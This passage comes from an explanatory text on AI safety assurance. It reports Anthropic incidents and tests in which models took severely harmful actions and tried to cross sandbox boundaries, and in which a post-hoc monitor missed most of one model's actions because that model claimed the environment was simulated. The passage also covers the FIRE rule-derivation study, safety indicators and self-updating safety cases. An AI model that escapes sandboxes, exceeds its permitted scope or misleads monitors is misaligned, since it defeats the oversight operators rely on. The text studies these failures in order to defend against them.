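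The classification may need revising. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. A record of calls and their effects remains useful even when the interpretation changes.

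Anthropic's tests of its existing safeguards show why one incident is not enough to judge a repair. Anthropic ran Claude Code's auto mode on records of the first three incidents. Auto mode would have denied 66 per cent of the actions taken by the model Mythos 5 and 55 per cent of those taken by Opus 4.7, but only 7 per cent of those taken by an internal research model. Another monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's stated reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the rate rose to about 50 per cent. Testing this monitor only on the Opus 4.7 incident would have missed the problem.

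The company also built new scenarios from the incidents and added them to its standard pre-release tests. One set gives the model a security exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Another gives it ordinary programming and data tasks that it can't complete without crossing a sandbox boundary.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
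|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 59% of runs |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 still acted harmfully in a third of the security exercises, although its results on the sandbox tasks alone would suggest the problem was solved. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad actions. In the security exercises, the two newer models acted harmfully only when they said the environment was a simulation, which it was. Anthropic says its testing probably still has gaps.

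### FIRE and policies derived from failed runs

*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tests a systematic way to turn failures into rules. The rules help agents complete tasks rather than keep them safe, but a gate's builders need a similar method. The tests used 87 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark and three models that the paper calls Luna, Terra and Sol.

The researchers ran each task twice without any rules and studied the failures. They set aside failures where the model lacked the ability to do the task, and grouped the rest by cause instead of by task. In a typical failure, the agent started a working server that shut down when the agent's session ended. For each group, they wrote down the risky state, the intervention, the behaviour that should follow and the condition for success. The rules could not name particular tasks. Most added an instruction to the agent's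 context at the risky moment, while two blocked an action. After trying 13 configurations for Terra, they froze a set of 11 rules and their method of analysis.

The main experiment used Terra on 30 tasks, with two attempts under each of five conditions. The rules were meant to apply to 14 of the tasks. In one condition, a sham rule interrupted the agent at the same moments with generic advice to review its work, which separates the effect of the rule's content from the effect of being interrupted. On those 14 tasks, the results were:

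| Condition | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Real rules | 17 of 28 |
| No rules | 11 of 28 |
| Sham rules | 10 of 28 |
| Always told to verify | 11 of 28 |
| Told to reconsider | 12 of 28 |

The real rules beat the sham by 25 percentage points, but with so few tasks the 95 per cent interval runs from 7 to 46 points, and the planned significance test gave $p = 0.061$. The evidence about behaviour is clearer. Under the real rules, the desired behaviour followed in 22 of the 24 attempts that the researchers could code automatically, compared with 11 to 14 of 24 under the other conditions, but only 12 of those 22 attempts succeeded.

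The rules never fired on the other 16 tasks, where success hardly changed, from 20 of 32 attempts without the rules to 21 with them. This shows that the rules did not interfere where they didn't apply, but it doesn't test them on unseen tasks, because these 16 came from the same population that the researchers used during development. Agarwal and Jain report no results on unseen tasks and say that the experiment does not establish generalisation. However, one rule, about keeping servers running, also helped the other two models. It raised success from 7 to 19 of 21 attempts for Sol and from 11 to 19 of 21 for Luna, though on only seven tasks.

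Across all 87 tasks, the share that Sol solved on both attempts rose from 64.4 to 73.6 per cent, but its broader rules fired on 81 tasks and increased costs by nearly half. Every model did worse on some tasks; Terra did worse on 11 and better on 21. The researchers founded the company that makes the underlying software, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Builders of a gate could adopt the frozen rules and the sham condition. They could also add the test missing from this study by deriving rules from half of their incidents and trying them on the other half.

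### Safety performance indicators

An incident shows that a claim in the safety case was false only after something has gone wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to detect this sooner. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and it belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has adequate support, even if nobody has come to harm. The office gate might have these:

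| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All mail passes through the gate | Mails in the mail server's log with no matching Allow in the gate's log | One |
| At most 1 per cent of files have a wrong label | Wrong labels in a monthly random sample of 300 files | Seven |
| Managers read deletion requests | Share of approvals within three seconds of the request | 5 per cent |

The threshold for the mail indicator is one, because a single unmatched mail disproves the claim. The threshold for the label indicator is harder to set. If the alarm went off at the first wrong label, it would go off in about 78 per cent of months even at a harmless true error rate of 0.5 per cent, and staff would soon ignore it. With a threshold of seven wrong labels, false alarms at that rate would be very rare, but if the true rate doubled from the permitted 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the alarm would have only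 about a 39 per cent chance of going off in any given month. A larger sample reduces both false alarms and missed problems.

An indicator also needs an agreed response. Under OpenAI's new arrangements, the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A firm with a small gate can respond more cautiously, for example by holding all outside mail until someone explains the unmatched message.

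### Safety cases that update themselves

If indicators and test results arrive continuously, software could keep the safety case current. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a machine-readable record for every safety claim. The record holds an identifier, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence, the context and a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters the component the claim is about. When a component changes, the software follows the recorded links to the claims that depend on it and rechecks only those.

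The proposal includes an illustrative case, a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents. It starts with 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate, and someone adds 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate. The software calculates the new accuracy without testing the combined set:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8000 + 0.80 \times 2000}{10\,000} = 0.92$$

Later, monitoring shows that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2 to 5 per cent. The software alerts the engineers because the rate is above the 3 per cent limit, and restores the previous version because the rate is also above 4 per cent.

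The main objection to automatic updating is that it can replace review. In Zhao's comparison with traditional safety cases, an automated decision to go ahead or stop replaces human approval. The calculation above shows one danger of this, because the figure of 0.92 is an average over documents. If users mostly ask about the new ones, accuracy will be closer to 80 per cent. The software only applies the formula, while a reviewer might also ask what people will use the new documents for.

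The software can also follow only the links that somebody recorded. Changing the calendar tool's permissions doesn't change the gate's program or its hash, so every claim about the gate stays green even if the tool can now send invitations. The indicator that compares the two logs might detect this once an invitation goes out, but only if the tool sends it through the same mail server.

Zhao accepts that some judgements are hard to measure, and suggests that the software could require a signed statement from an expert before it approves a release. This helps only if the expert checks the release carefully before signing. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

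For the office gate, a sensible rule is to let software withdraw approval on its own but renew it only in limited cases. Software could renew the affected rows after a routine update to the gate's code if all their tests pass again. A new tool, a new use or an incident calls the list itself into question, so a person should review the argument before the gate goes back into service. A second person should regularly check a sample of the warnings that reviewers dismissed.
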